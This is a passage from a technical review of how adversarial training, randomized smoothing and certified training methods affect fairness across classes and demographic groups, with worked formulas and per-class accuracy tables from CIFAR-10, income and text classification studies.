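Rivas and Frank also tried to reduce the parity gap during adversarial training. They set a "fairness budget", a limit on the squared difference between the average probabilities of high income that the model assigns to men and to women. With a budget of 0.015, the averages may differ by at most √0.015, or about 12 percentage points.

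This roughly halved the parity gap but reversed the opportunity gap. On clean data, both models became more likely to correctly classify high-earning women than high-earning men. The logistic regression's gap went from 17.3 points in men's favour to 3.0 in women's, and the neural network's from 8.7 in men's favour to 8.7 in women's. Under the tightest budget and the strongest attack, the gaps in women's favour were 19.9 and 22.5 points.

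The two standards conflict when the groups have different shares of high earners. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes. A perfect model has no opportunity gap but a parity gap of 20 points. If it must instead classify 20% of each group as high earners, it has to overlook at least a third of the high-earning men, while it can still recognise every high-earning woman. In general, with p for a group's share of high earners, TPR for its true-positive rate and FPR for its false-positive rate:

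parity gap = p(men) · [TPR(men) − TPR(women)] + (1 − p(men)) · [FPR(men) − FPR(women)] + [p(men) − p(women)] · [TPR(women) − FPR(women)]

If men are more often high earners and the model is better than chance for women, the last term is positive. The parity gap can then reach zero only if men have a lower true-positive or false-positive rate than women.

In the logistic regression, women's true-positive rate rose by 4.5 points and men's fell by 15.8. This relative change of 20.3 points was larger than the original opportunity gap of 17.3 points, so the gap reversed. The share of men classified as high earners fell by 8.4 points, while the share of women rose by only 1.0, so most of the progress towards parity came from classifying fewer men as high earners.

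The reversal came from the fairness budget, since adversarial training alone left the opportunity gap in men's favour. Rivas and Frank did not apply the same budget to an ordinary model, so the experiment cannot show whether adversarial training makes a reversal more or less likely. (Requirements of this kind can also weaken robustness, as *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) found.)

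### Robustness as individual fairness

There is also a good argument that robustness and fairness are allies. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness through Awareness*, proposed that a fair system should treat similar people similarly. They expressed this as a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output can change as the input changes:

D( M(x), M(y) ) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y

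M(x) gives the probability of each possible decision about person x. D measures how differently the system treats two people, and d measures how much they differ in ways that should matter for the decision. For example, if d is 0.05 for two loan applicants, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points.

Robustness also requires that a small change in the input not change the output much, but it defines "small" differently. For images, it uses a norm that treats every pixel alike. A fair distance between people should count a change of race as small or zero, even if it changes the numbers in the data a lot.

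The two requirements have the same form, so the same proof techniques work for both. Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, certify that a network's output varies by no more than a chosen tolerance among all people within a fair distance r of a given person. They enclose all those people in a box that is long in the direction of protected attributes and narrow in the others. If the fair distance comes from a matrix S, the box extends r√Sⱼⱼ on each side for feature j. With r = 1 and diagonal entries of 100 for a protected attribute and 0.01 for income, it extends 10 units on each side for the protected attribute and 0.1 for income. Interval arithmetic then bounds the network's output over the whole box.

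This takes about as much computing as running the network twice. Earlier exact methods were meant to guarantee fairness for every conceivable input, and one needed up to 12 hours to train a network with 32 hidden units. Wicker and colleagues point out that such a guarantee would have to cover unrealistic inputs, such as a three-year-old billionaire applying for a business loan. They instead certify average fairness over all populations close enough to the observed one, and can train networks about a hundred times larger.

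A network can be robust in the usual sense without being fair in this one. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, give a tiny example network with a protected attribute x₁, which runs from 0 to 8, and an ordinary feature x₂. Its output works out as:

f = 1 − 0.1 · [ max(0, x₁ + 6x₂) + max(0, x₁ − 6x₂) ]

The decision is "yes" if f is zero or more. For a person with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0, f is 0.2, so the decision is "yes". Whether that decision is robust depends on which changes to the inputs are considered.

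| Permitted changes | Lowest output | Is the answer always yes? |
|---|---|---|
| Both features by up to 0.5 | 0.1 | Yes |
| x₂ by up to 1, x₁ fixed | 0 | Yes |
| x₁ anywhere from 0 to 8, x₂ fixed | −0.6 | No |
| x₁ anywhere from 0 to 8, x₂ by up to 1 | −0.6 | No |

This network would pass a standard robustness test with a radius of 0.5, even though changing only the protected attribute can turn a yes into a no. Adversarial training on small changes to every feature may not fix that. Training on the last two sets of changes would address it directly.

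Ma, Xuan and colleagues use interval bounds to repair networks that fail such a test. Their method adjusts the network to narrow the bounds, then solves for changes to its last layer that guarantee consistent answers for a chosen list of people and everyone similar to them. The guarantee covers only those people, but the method also improved fairness on the full data by an average of 95.9% across four datasets, compared with 71.4% for the best earlier method.

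A model can have a large gap between groups even if changing only a person's sex never changes its answers. Rivas and Frank's models met this condition because they did not receive sex as an input. They still had parity gaps of nearly 19 points, because other inputs differed between men and women.

The Lipschitz condition guarantees a small gap between groups only when the groups are similar. To find the limit on the gap, we match each member of one group with a member of the other so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. If the condition holds for every pair, the groups' approval rates can't differ by more than that average. The limit is 3 percentage points if partners are 0.03 apart on average, and 50 points if they are 0.5 apart.

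To narrow the gap between groups, the permitted changes therefore have to include features correlated with the protected attribute, not just the attribute itself. For example, a model might have to ignore the difference between "husband" and "wife". Including weekly working hours would be more controversial, because they are correlated with sex but also help to predict income for legitimate reasons. The model would lose accuracy, and someone would have to decide whether a difference in hours should affect the prediction.

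### Word substitutions in text

In text, a single word often identifies the protected group. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe classifiers that labelled "Some people are gay" as toxic but "Some people are straight" as harmless. They treat fairness as robustness to replacing one identity term with another, and measure how much a classifier's output changes after the replacement. One of their remedies penalises any difference between the outputs on the original sentence and on the altered one, much as TRADES does with a picture and its attacked copy.

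*Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a less direct connection, using certified training against word substitutions. This training aims to guarantee that a classifier gives the same answer when synonyms replace words in a text. Checking every version is impractical, because a 20-word sentence with five alternatives for each word has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Interval arithmetic can cover them all without checking each one. The program represents each word as a list of numbers, finds the range of each number across the word and its permitted substitutes, and uses these ranges to calculate bounds on the classifier's output.

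Pruksachatkun and colleagues found that certified training improved fairness on several text classification tasks, as measured by equal opportunity and equalized odds. Combining it with a method designed to reduce bias improved both fairness and robustness. Sooksatra and Rivas found the opposite on income data, possibly because the two studies allowed different changes to the inputs. Training against synonym swaps discourages a classifier from relying too heavily on particular words, including words that are more common in texts about one group. The attack on income data did not change the fields most closely tied to sex.

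The benefit is still indirect, because synonym lists would not normally give "straight" as a substitute for "gay". A classifier could pass every synonym test and still make the error that Garg and colleagues describe.

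## Does randomized smoothing have the same side effect?

Randomized smoothing also lowers accuracy much more for some classes than for others, and on CIFAR-10 cats are again among the worst affected. The gap widens as the noise increases, until even the best class does badly. Part of the cause may be specific to smoothing, because voting over noisy copies of an input can shrink the range of inputs a network assigns to a class. But smoothing also lowers average accuracy, and when the two methods are compared at a similar average, its gap between CIFAR-10 classes appears to be no wider than the gap after adversarial training.

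### From a vote to a guarantee

Smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of a picture x, each labelled by an existing network, the base classifier f. The noise added to each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier's answer is:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + noise) = c )

Colour values run from 0 to 1 here, so σ = 0.5 is very heavy noise.

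Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that f puts in the winning class, and p_B the share for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the picture with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28. Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 90% of a picture's noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". The certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The radius falls to 0.13 if f labels 60% of the copies "cat", and rises to 1.16 if it labels 99% "cat".

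The proof uses the worst base classifier that could have produced the same vote. An attacker who shifts the picture by δ also shifts all its noisy copies by δ. The classifier that loses the most votes to this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. With two classes, its share for the winning class falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.64 reduces the share from 90% to 50%. No other base classifier with the same initial share can lose more, so the guarantee holds for any network.

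The program can only estimate the shares. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. They then used 100,000 new copies to calculate a lower limit for p_A with 99.9% confidence, and assumed that all other votes went to a single rival class. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the lower limit is about 89.7% and the certified radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. If the limit is 50% or less, the program abstains. Even a unanimous vote gives a lower limit of only about 99.993%, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Large certified radii therefore require heavy noise or far more samples.

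A network trained only on clean pictures classifies very noisy ones poorly. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy pictures too.

### Why voting can shrink a class

In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) studied how the vote changes a class's decision region, the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. Cohen and colleagues had shown that smoothing does not move a flat boundary between two classes. The effect therefore depends on the boundary being curved, so the theorems about bell curves and linear classifiers do not cover it.

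Suppose there are two classes and the region of class 1 is a ball. At any point on the ball's surface, a flat plane touches the ball. The ball fills only part of one side of this plane, and half of the point's noisy copies land on the other side. Fewer than half therefore land inside the ball, so the vote goes to class 2. The region of class 1 shrinks at any noise level, and class 2 gains the space that class 1 loses. The same argument applies to any region without dents or holes, unless a single flat boundary separates it from the other class.

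The region can shrink severely when there are many dimensions. Random noise is then nearly at right angles to any given direction, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance of a noisy copy from the ball's centre. Smoothing shrinks a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions to a radius of about √(1 − dσ²). With 50 dimensions and σ = 0.1, the radius falls to about 0.71.

The centre receives more votes for class 1 than any other point, so the region vanishes once fewer than half of the centre's noisy copies stay inside the ball. For a ball of radius 1, Mohapatra and colleagues calculated that this happens at σ = 0.651 in 3 dimensions and at about σ = 0.14 in 50 dimensions.

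With c classes, a class needs at least a 1/c share of the votes to win. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that any region that fits inside a ball of radius ρ has vanished by the time σ reaches:

σ = ρ · √(c/d)

This is an upper limit, so the region may vanish at a smaller value. For two classes and a ball of radius 1, the formula gives 0.82 in 3 dimensions and 0.20 in 50 dimensions.

Some regions extend forever in one direction, like a cone. Smoothing doesn't make a cone vanish, but its tip retreats by a distance proportional to σ. In two dimensions with two classes, the tip of a right-angled corner retreats by 0.77σ, and the tips of narrower cones retreat further. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that, with the ten classes and 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the tip retreats for any cone whose sides make an angle of less than 83° with its axis, where 90° would be a flat boundary.

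It is unclear how well these shapes describe real networks. All possible pictures fit inside a ball of radius √d/2. Mohapatra and colleagues note that if a class's region also fitted inside that ball, no picture in the class could be certified once σ reached 0.708. For CIFAR-10, a direct calculation gives a smaller limit, about 0.5, and at σ = 0.51 the class would lose every vote, even if the other votes were split among nine classes. Yet in their experiment at σ = 1.00, the worst class still had 20.8% accuracy. Every class's region in those networks must therefore extend beyond the ball, which is possible because a network also assigns classes to inputs that are not valid pictures.

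In theory, then, smoothing could harm compact classes. But Mohapatra and colleagues did not measure the shape of any real class's region, so we can't tell whether this is why smoothing harms the cat class. Noise may also hide the details that distinguish cats from dogs.

### Class accuracy on CIFAR-10

Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy pictures and smoothed each one with the same level of noise. The table shows the clean accuracy of the smoothed classifiers. They did not list average accuracy, but it can be estimated from two averages they did list, the certified radius over all pictures (counting errors as zero) and the certified radius over correctly classified pictures alone.

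| σ | Worst class | Best class | Accuracy gap | Average accuracy (approximate) | Average radius, correct pictures | Average radius, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 25.6 points | 82% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 33.8 points | 75% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 39.5 points | 64% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 52.0 points | 47% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
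| 1.50 | 9.8% | 61.2% | 51.4 points | 35% | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 47.8 points | 27% | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 39.8 points | 18% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

The accuracy gap between the best and worst classes doubles between σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00. It then narrows, but only because the best class becomes less accurate while the worst class has little accuracy left to lose. At σ = 3.00, the best class is about 34 times as accurate as the worst.

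An ordinary network's accuracy already ranged from 78% to 96% across classes, a gap of 18 points. Smoothing with the lightest noise widened that gap by about 8 points.

More noise keeps raising the average certified radius of the pictures that the classifier gets right. But the classifier also gets fewer pictures right, and the average radius over all pictures peaks at σ = 0.50. Beyond that point, more noise strengthens the guarantees for some pictures but makes the classifier get others wrong, and these belong disproportionately to the weak classes.

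These are mostly the same classes that do badly after adversarial training. One network at σ = 0.12 had 67% accuracy on cats and 92% on cars, and another at σ = 1.00 had 22% on cats and 68% on ships. Xu and colleagues also tested smoothing on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5, and found that both clean and certified errors were high for cats and dogs and relatively low for cars and ships. They argue that smoothing indirectly serves the same goal as adversarial training, because it also makes adversarial examples near each picture less likely.

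As with adversarial training, the wider gap may just be a result of lower accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) has better data for checking this because it averages each result over eight runs. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's numbers.

| σ | Average clean accuracy | Standard deviation between classes | Relative spread, from accuracies | Relative spread, from error rates |
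|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 85.1% | 7.6 points | 9% | 51% |
| 0.25 | 79.2% | 9.7 points | 12% | 47% |
| 0.50 | 67.4% | 12.2 points | 18% | 37% |

Average error more than doubled between the lightest and heaviest noise, while the standard deviation across classes grew by 61%. If every class's error had grown in proportion, the standard deviation would have reached 16.6 points instead of 12.2. The rise in average error is therefore more than enough to explain the wider spread.

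In a rough comparison, smoothing looks no worse than adversarial training at similar clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network in Xu and colleagues' main table had an average clean accuracy of 83.8% and a standard deviation between classes of 9.2 points. Smoothing at σ = 0.12 had a slightly higher average accuracy and a standard deviation of 7.6 points. The networks differ in design, and the two methods protect against different attacks, so the comparison doesn't show which is fairer at the same level of protection.

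### Why training on noise helps only partly

The gaps are far larger when a network was not trained on noise. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed ordinary networks and listed the class accuracies from lowest to highest.

| Dataset and σ | Worst class | Median class | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no smoothing | 78% | 91% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
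| ImageNet, no smoothing | 14% | 78% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0% | 10% | 82% |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 56% |

Mohapatra and colleagues see this as evidence that the vote itself causes bias. A simpler explanation is that a network trained without noise gives nearly every noisy picture the same label, so that class scores close to 100% and the rest close to zero. Benz and colleagues saw a milder version when an ordinary network labelled many noisy pictures as frogs.

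At σ = 0.12, training on noisy pictures raises the worst class's accuracy from 0% to about 68%. Mohapatra and colleagues also explain this by geometry. A compact class has more of its pictures near the edge of its region, so adding noise to the training pictures expands that region more than others. This offsets some of the shrinkage, but heavy noise can expand the region too much.

They demonstrate this with a toy problem on a line. Classes A and B are equally common. All of A lies at 0, while 80% of B lies at −0.1 and 20% at 0.9. With σ = 0.1, the best classifier for the noisy data gets every point right after smoothing. With σ = 0.25, the noise blurs together the points at 0 and −0.1. All of A but only 80% of B lies there, so the classifier labels that whole area as A. After the vote, accuracy is 100% for A and 20% for B.

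Noise training also rewards correct answers on individual noisy copies, while the smoothed classifier needs only a majority of each picture's copies to be labeled correctly. For example, one network might correctly label 95% of a car's copies and 40% of a cat's, mistaking the rest of the cat's copies for a dog. Another might correctly label 60% of the copies of both pictures. The first network has the higher average, 67.5% against 60%, but a majority vote over its answers gets the cat wrong. With the second network, the vote gets both pictures right.

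Standard noise training makes one noisy copy of each picture at a time. Mohapatra and colleagues tried using more, to represent the noise more accurately. At σ = 0.12, ten copies raised accuracy on the worst class from 67% to 76% and narrowed the gap from 27 points to 20. At σ = 1.00, they narrowed it only from 51 points to 46. With 50 copies the gap widened again, and at σ = 0.50 accuracy on the worst class was 0%. Mohapatra and colleagues take this as a sign of a deeper problem with noise training, although a failed training run could also produce a result that extreme.

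Another approach adapts the noise to each picture, using less near the decision boundary and more elsewhere. Súkeník and colleagues tested a version that sets the noise by the picture's distance to its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data. It left the spread between CIFAR-10 classes almost unchanged, at 12.0 points instead of 12.2 for σ = 0.50.

Their theory explains why the benefit was so small. A guarantee has to cover every altered version of a picture, and each version would have its own noise level. In high dimensions, even a small difference between these levels makes the proof fail. For example, when the classifier assigns 99.9% of a CIFAR-10 picture's noisy copies to one class, the proof fails for any altered version whose noise level is more than about 5% lower. So noise levels can hardly differ between similar pictures.

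### Certified accuracy in the worst class

Much of the inequality in the guarantees doesn't show up in clean accuracy. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports certified accuracy for the worst class, measured on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, 50 from each class. The table gives the results at σ = 0.5 for a network with standard noise training, before and after the paper's remedy.

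| Certified ℓ2 radius | All classes, before | Worst class, before | All classes, after | Worst class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 59.4% | 36% | 59.8% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 54.6% | 26% | 54.6% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 14% | 41.2% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 23.4% | 2% | 23.6% | 4% |

Before the remedy, the worst class's certified accuracy was 21 to 29 percentage points below the average at every radius, but it fell from 61% of the average at a radius of 0.12 to 9% at a radius of 1.0.

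The radius formula suggests why. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.12 requires about 60% of the votes, while a radius of 1.0 requires nearly 98%. If the network classifies many noisy copies of a cat image as "dog", "cat" may still win the vote, but seldom by enough to certify a large radius.

Jin and colleagues also tested networks trained with both noise and adversarial attacks. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.0, adding the attacks raised overall certified accuracy from 23.4% to 31.0%, but certified accuracy on the worst class stayed at 2%.

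With 50 pictures per class, these figures are rough. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the 2% figure is a single picture, so the true value could plausibly be as high as 10%. Picking the lowest of ten uncertain figures also exaggerates the gap. If every class really had a certified accuracy of 59.4%, the worst of the ten would score about 49% on average. The measured 36% is far enough below that to suggest a real gap, though probably a smaller one than the table shows.

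A class's results also depend on which mistakes count. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapts the guarantee to cover only mistakes that a user considers harmful, such as labelling a malignant tumour benign. It replaces p_B, the runner-up's share, with the largest share among the harmful answers. The resulting radius is at least as large as the standard one, as long as the winning class is not itself a harmful answer.

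Suppose that σ is 0.5 and a picture of a cat gets 50% of its votes for "cat", 45% for "dog" and at most 1% for any vehicle. The standard procedure can't certify the picture at all, but no change smaller than 0.58 can make the smoothed classifier call it a vehicle. Robust networks mostly confuse cats with other animals, so the cat class could look much less vulnerable if only vehicle mistakes mattered.

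### Penalising the errors of the worst class

Jin and colleagues' remedy changes how heavily training penalises different mistakes. It starts from a confusion matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is the share of class j that the smoothed classifier wrongly labels as i. The diagonal, where correct answers would go, contains zeros, so each column adds up to that class's error rate. The worst-class error is the largest column sum.

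Jin and colleagues prove that the worst-class error on new pictures is at most the sum of two terms. The first is a constant times the matrix's largest eigenvalue on the training pictures, which measures how strongly the mistakes concentrate in certain combinations of classes. The second depends on the network's weights and the number of training pictures per class. Earlier methods already control the weights, so they try to reduce the eigenvalue.

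The procedure repeats three steps in each pass through the training data:

1. Smooth the current network, using 100 noisy copies per picture, and record its confusion matrix on the training set.
2. Calculate how much each entry of the matrix contributes to the largest eigenvalue.
3. Train on noisy pictures as usual, with an extra penalty for each kind of mistake in proportion to its contribution.

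A count of mistakes has no useful gradient, so the extra penalty uses a smooth measure of how far the network's output is from the correct label.

In an invented example with three classes, the classifier labels 50% of cats as dogs and 10% as ships, 30% of dogs as cats and 5% as ships, and 5% of ships as cats and 5% as dogs. The penalty weight is 0.97 for cats labelled as dogs, 0.20 for cats labelled as ships and only 0.001 for dogs labelled as cats. Training then concentrates almost entirely on cats, the class with the most errors. Training does little to reduce errors on dogs until the next confusion matrix shows that dogs have become the worst class.

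The name of the method is slightly misleading. The procedure calculates the largest singular value, which equals the largest eigenvalue for symmetric matrices but not for confusion matrices in general. If a network labelled 60% of cats as dogs and made no other mistakes, the largest eigenvalue would be 0 and the largest singular value 0.6. Reducing the singular value makes more sense, because it can't be zero while a class still has errors.

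Training with the penalty for ten more passes after standard noise training raised the worst class's certified accuracy by 2 to 10 points at every noise level and radius where certification was possible. Overall certified accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. Four earlier methods designed to make adversarial training fairer usually helped the worst class less.

It is encouraging that the results all point in the same direction, but a gain of 6 points means three more pictures out of 50, and the lead over the best earlier method was often a single picture. The results for different radii also use the same test pictures, so they are not independent. Jin and colleagues do not report results for a network given ten more passes of ordinary noise training, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

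Jin and colleagues also tested Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. The base network was trained on 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. At a radius of 0.15, its certified accuracy was 37.2% overall and 2% for the worst class. The penalty raised worst-class accuracy to 4% and left overall accuracy unchanged. At a radius of zero, it raised worst-class accuracy from 26% to 32%. However, they chose the worst class before applying the penalty and then retested only that class, so a different class may have been the worst afterwards.

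### Denoisers and demographic groups

Newer forms of smoothing can avoid training the classifier on noise. In denoised smoothing, a second model removes the noise from each copy before a standard classifier labels it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that the guarantee still holds. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser can be treated as part of it.

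Diffusion models make good denoisers because they generate pictures by removing noise step by step. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) says they achieve state-of-the-art results with off-the-shelf parts. But according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing still certifies robustness only to small changes and lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

A denoiser could narrow or widen the gap between classes. It could narrow the gap by removing the need for noise training, since that training can expand the regions assigned to some classes too much. But if noise hides the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, the denoiser may fill in the wrong ones, turning more cats into dogs than cars into trucks. Comparing certified accuracy for each class with and without a denoiser would show whether the gap narrows or widens.

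Smoothing could also widen the accuracy gap between demographic groups that have different mixes of classes. Suppose a classifier of people had a 52-point accuracy gap between its best and worst classes, as on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00. If one group had an extra 10% of its members in the worst class instead of the best, that alone would lower the group's accuracy by about 5 points.

This also complicates measuring robustness bias with certified radii, which Nanda and colleagues tried on UTKFace with age brackets as the classes. If smoothing shrinks the decision regions for some age brackets, groups with many members in those brackets will get smaller radii, even if their images are no easier to attack in the original network.

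## Do other certified methods have it too?

Methods that prove robustness without noise probably favour some classes too, but few researchers have published results for each class. The clearest figures are for a 2018 network trained with a method called convex relaxation. Its certified accuracy was 64% on trucks and 43% on dogs. For linear classifiers, certified training and adversarial training minimise the same loss, so they produce the same gaps between classes. For deep networks, theory doesn't show which produces wider gaps.

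### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest form of certified training, replaces each number in a network with a range. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons, which output max(0, 2x) and max(0, x). The margin in favour of the correct class is the first output minus the second, and the network is correct when the margin is positive. At x = 2, the neurons output 4 and 2, so the margin is 2.

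Now suppose an attacker can change x by up to 1, so that it lies anywhere between 1 and 3.

| Quantity | True range | IBP range |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
| Second neuron | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Margin | 1 to 3 | −1 to 5 |

IBP computes each neuron's output range exactly. But to compute a lower bound on the margin, it combines the first neuron's lowest output, which occurs only at x = 1, with the second neuron's highest, which occurs only at x = 3, even though no input produces both. The true margin never falls below 1 in this range, so the prediction doesn't change, but IBP can't certify that. It can certify this input only for radii below 2/3, while the true limit is 2.

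At radius ε, the true worst-case margin is 2 − ε and the IBP bound is 2 − 3ε, which is what the true margin would be if the attacker were three times as strong. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the width of the true range divided by the width of the IBP range, so an exact bound has a tightness of 1. Here the tightness is 2/6, or one third.

### How loose bounds restrain a network

The IBP bound is loose because the two neurons' effects partly cancel. Raising x by 1 adds 2 to the margin through the first neuron and takes away 1 through the second. The exact calculation subtracts the second effect from the first, while IBP adds their sizes. Training on IBP bounds therefore favours networks in which the paths from an input to an output don't have opposing effects. In this small network, deleting the second neuron and halving the weight on the first would give the same margin for every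 positive x, with an exact bound.

Larger networks usually have to give up some flexibility for the bound to be exact. Mao and colleagues studied when the bound is exact for every input in two-layer linear networks. If such a network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, an exact bound lets the designer freely choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs that determine whether each input raises or lowers each output. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 signs out of 100.

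Suppose that pointed ears raise the scores for both "cat" and "dog", and a long snout raises the score for "dog". The rule then requires a long snout to raise the score for "cat" as well, so the network can separate the two animals only by how much each score rises. IBP might therefore reduce accuracy especially for similar classes, which share most of their features. This is an inference from linear networks, and real networks can tolerate somewhat loose bounds.

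In Mao and colleagues' experiments on deep networks, IBP training raised tightness almost to 1. Adversarial training barely raised it, so those networks had higher clean accuracy but were harder to certify. Training on more precise bounds usually gives worse results than IBP, because those bounds make optimisation harder.

Newer methods soften the constraint. SABR applies interval bounds only to a small region around an adversarial example, instead of the whole set of permitted changes. MTL-IBP mixes the two kinds of training, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

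loss = α · (IBP upper bound on the worst-case loss) + (1 − α) · (loss under a PGD attack)

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned plain IBP and CROWN-IBP, which adds a more precise bound on the network's output. Each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and the table gives one good setting for each on CIFAR-10.

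| Method | Clean accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.4% | 55.5% | 52.6% | 35.1% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.8% | 59.9% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |

At 8/255 the newer methods are hardly better than plain IBP, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress there has stalled. A 2025 benchmark, CTBench, had already reached certified accuracies of 64.4% and 35.4% at the two radii. Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues got worse results when they tuned on separate images.

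In 2024, *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* reported that the best accuracy from certified training on CIFAR-10 was typically half that of ordinary training. That estimate is still roughly right for perturbations of 8/255, but it greatly understates clean accuracy at 2/255.

### Convex relaxation and Lipschitz networks

Convex relaxation accounts for all the neurons responding to the same input. It loses precision only at neurons that an attacker could switch on or off. Both neurons in the example stay on when x is between 1 and 3, so convex relaxation finds the true lowest margin of 1 and certifies the answer.

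Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, z), where z can be anywhere from −1 to 3. The relaxation allows every output between max(0, z) and the straight line 0.75(z + 1), which joins the two ends of the curve. At z = 0 the real output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.75. These small errors build up over many neurons.

A Lipschitz network has a built-in limit on how fast its scores can change. If the input moves by an ℓ2 distance r, the whole list of class scores moves by at most L·r. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate:

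certified ℓ2 radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.35. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a limit for the whole network, so designers usually hold every layer to 1. Without such a constraint, a large lead is little evidence of robustness. For one CIFAR-10 picture, an ordinary network's lead fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

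The constraint limits what the network can express, which makes large leads hard to produce (*LiST*, 2026). Brau and colleagues describe the loss functions for these networks as ways of sharing out a fixed amount of margin. One common loss stops rewarding a bigger lead once a picture reaches the target radius. Another pushes less on pictures well past the target, which leaves more capacity for the rest. If cars have margin to spare and cats don't, these losses might narrow the gap between them. They might just as well favour borderline pictures from every class and leave the hardest cats no better off.

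The same L applies everywhere, so overestimating it shrinks every class's certificates in the same proportion. But a network's scores may change more slowly around images of cars than around images of cats. Cars would then be even more robust, relative to cats, than their certificates suggest.

Brau and colleagues also show that the radius formula for randomized smoothing is a case of this one. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the vote shares gives them a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, so adding more noise amounts to setting a stricter limit on that constant. On CIFAR-10, more noise widened the gap between classes, up to the point where even the best class did badly. A stricter limit might also widen the gap in a Lipschitz network, although smoothing blurs the images and a Lipschitz network does not.

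### Certified accuracy by class

Evaluations of certified training usually report only two averages, clean accuracy and certified accuracy. The most direct evidence on separate classes comes from Zhang and Evans (2018), *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, who wanted to concentrate certificates on the most harmful mistakes, such as labelling a malicious program as safe. For comparison, they trained baseline networks with convex relaxation, which treats all mistakes alike, and reported the certified error for a few classes. The table converts their figures to certified accuracy. In each row, the last column comes from a separate network trained to protect only that class.

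| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Class | Baseline | Network trained to protect this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | Digit 0 | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Digit 2 | 85.7% | 96.3% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Digit 8 | 77.7% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Truck | 64.4% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Dog | 42.8% | 71.1% |

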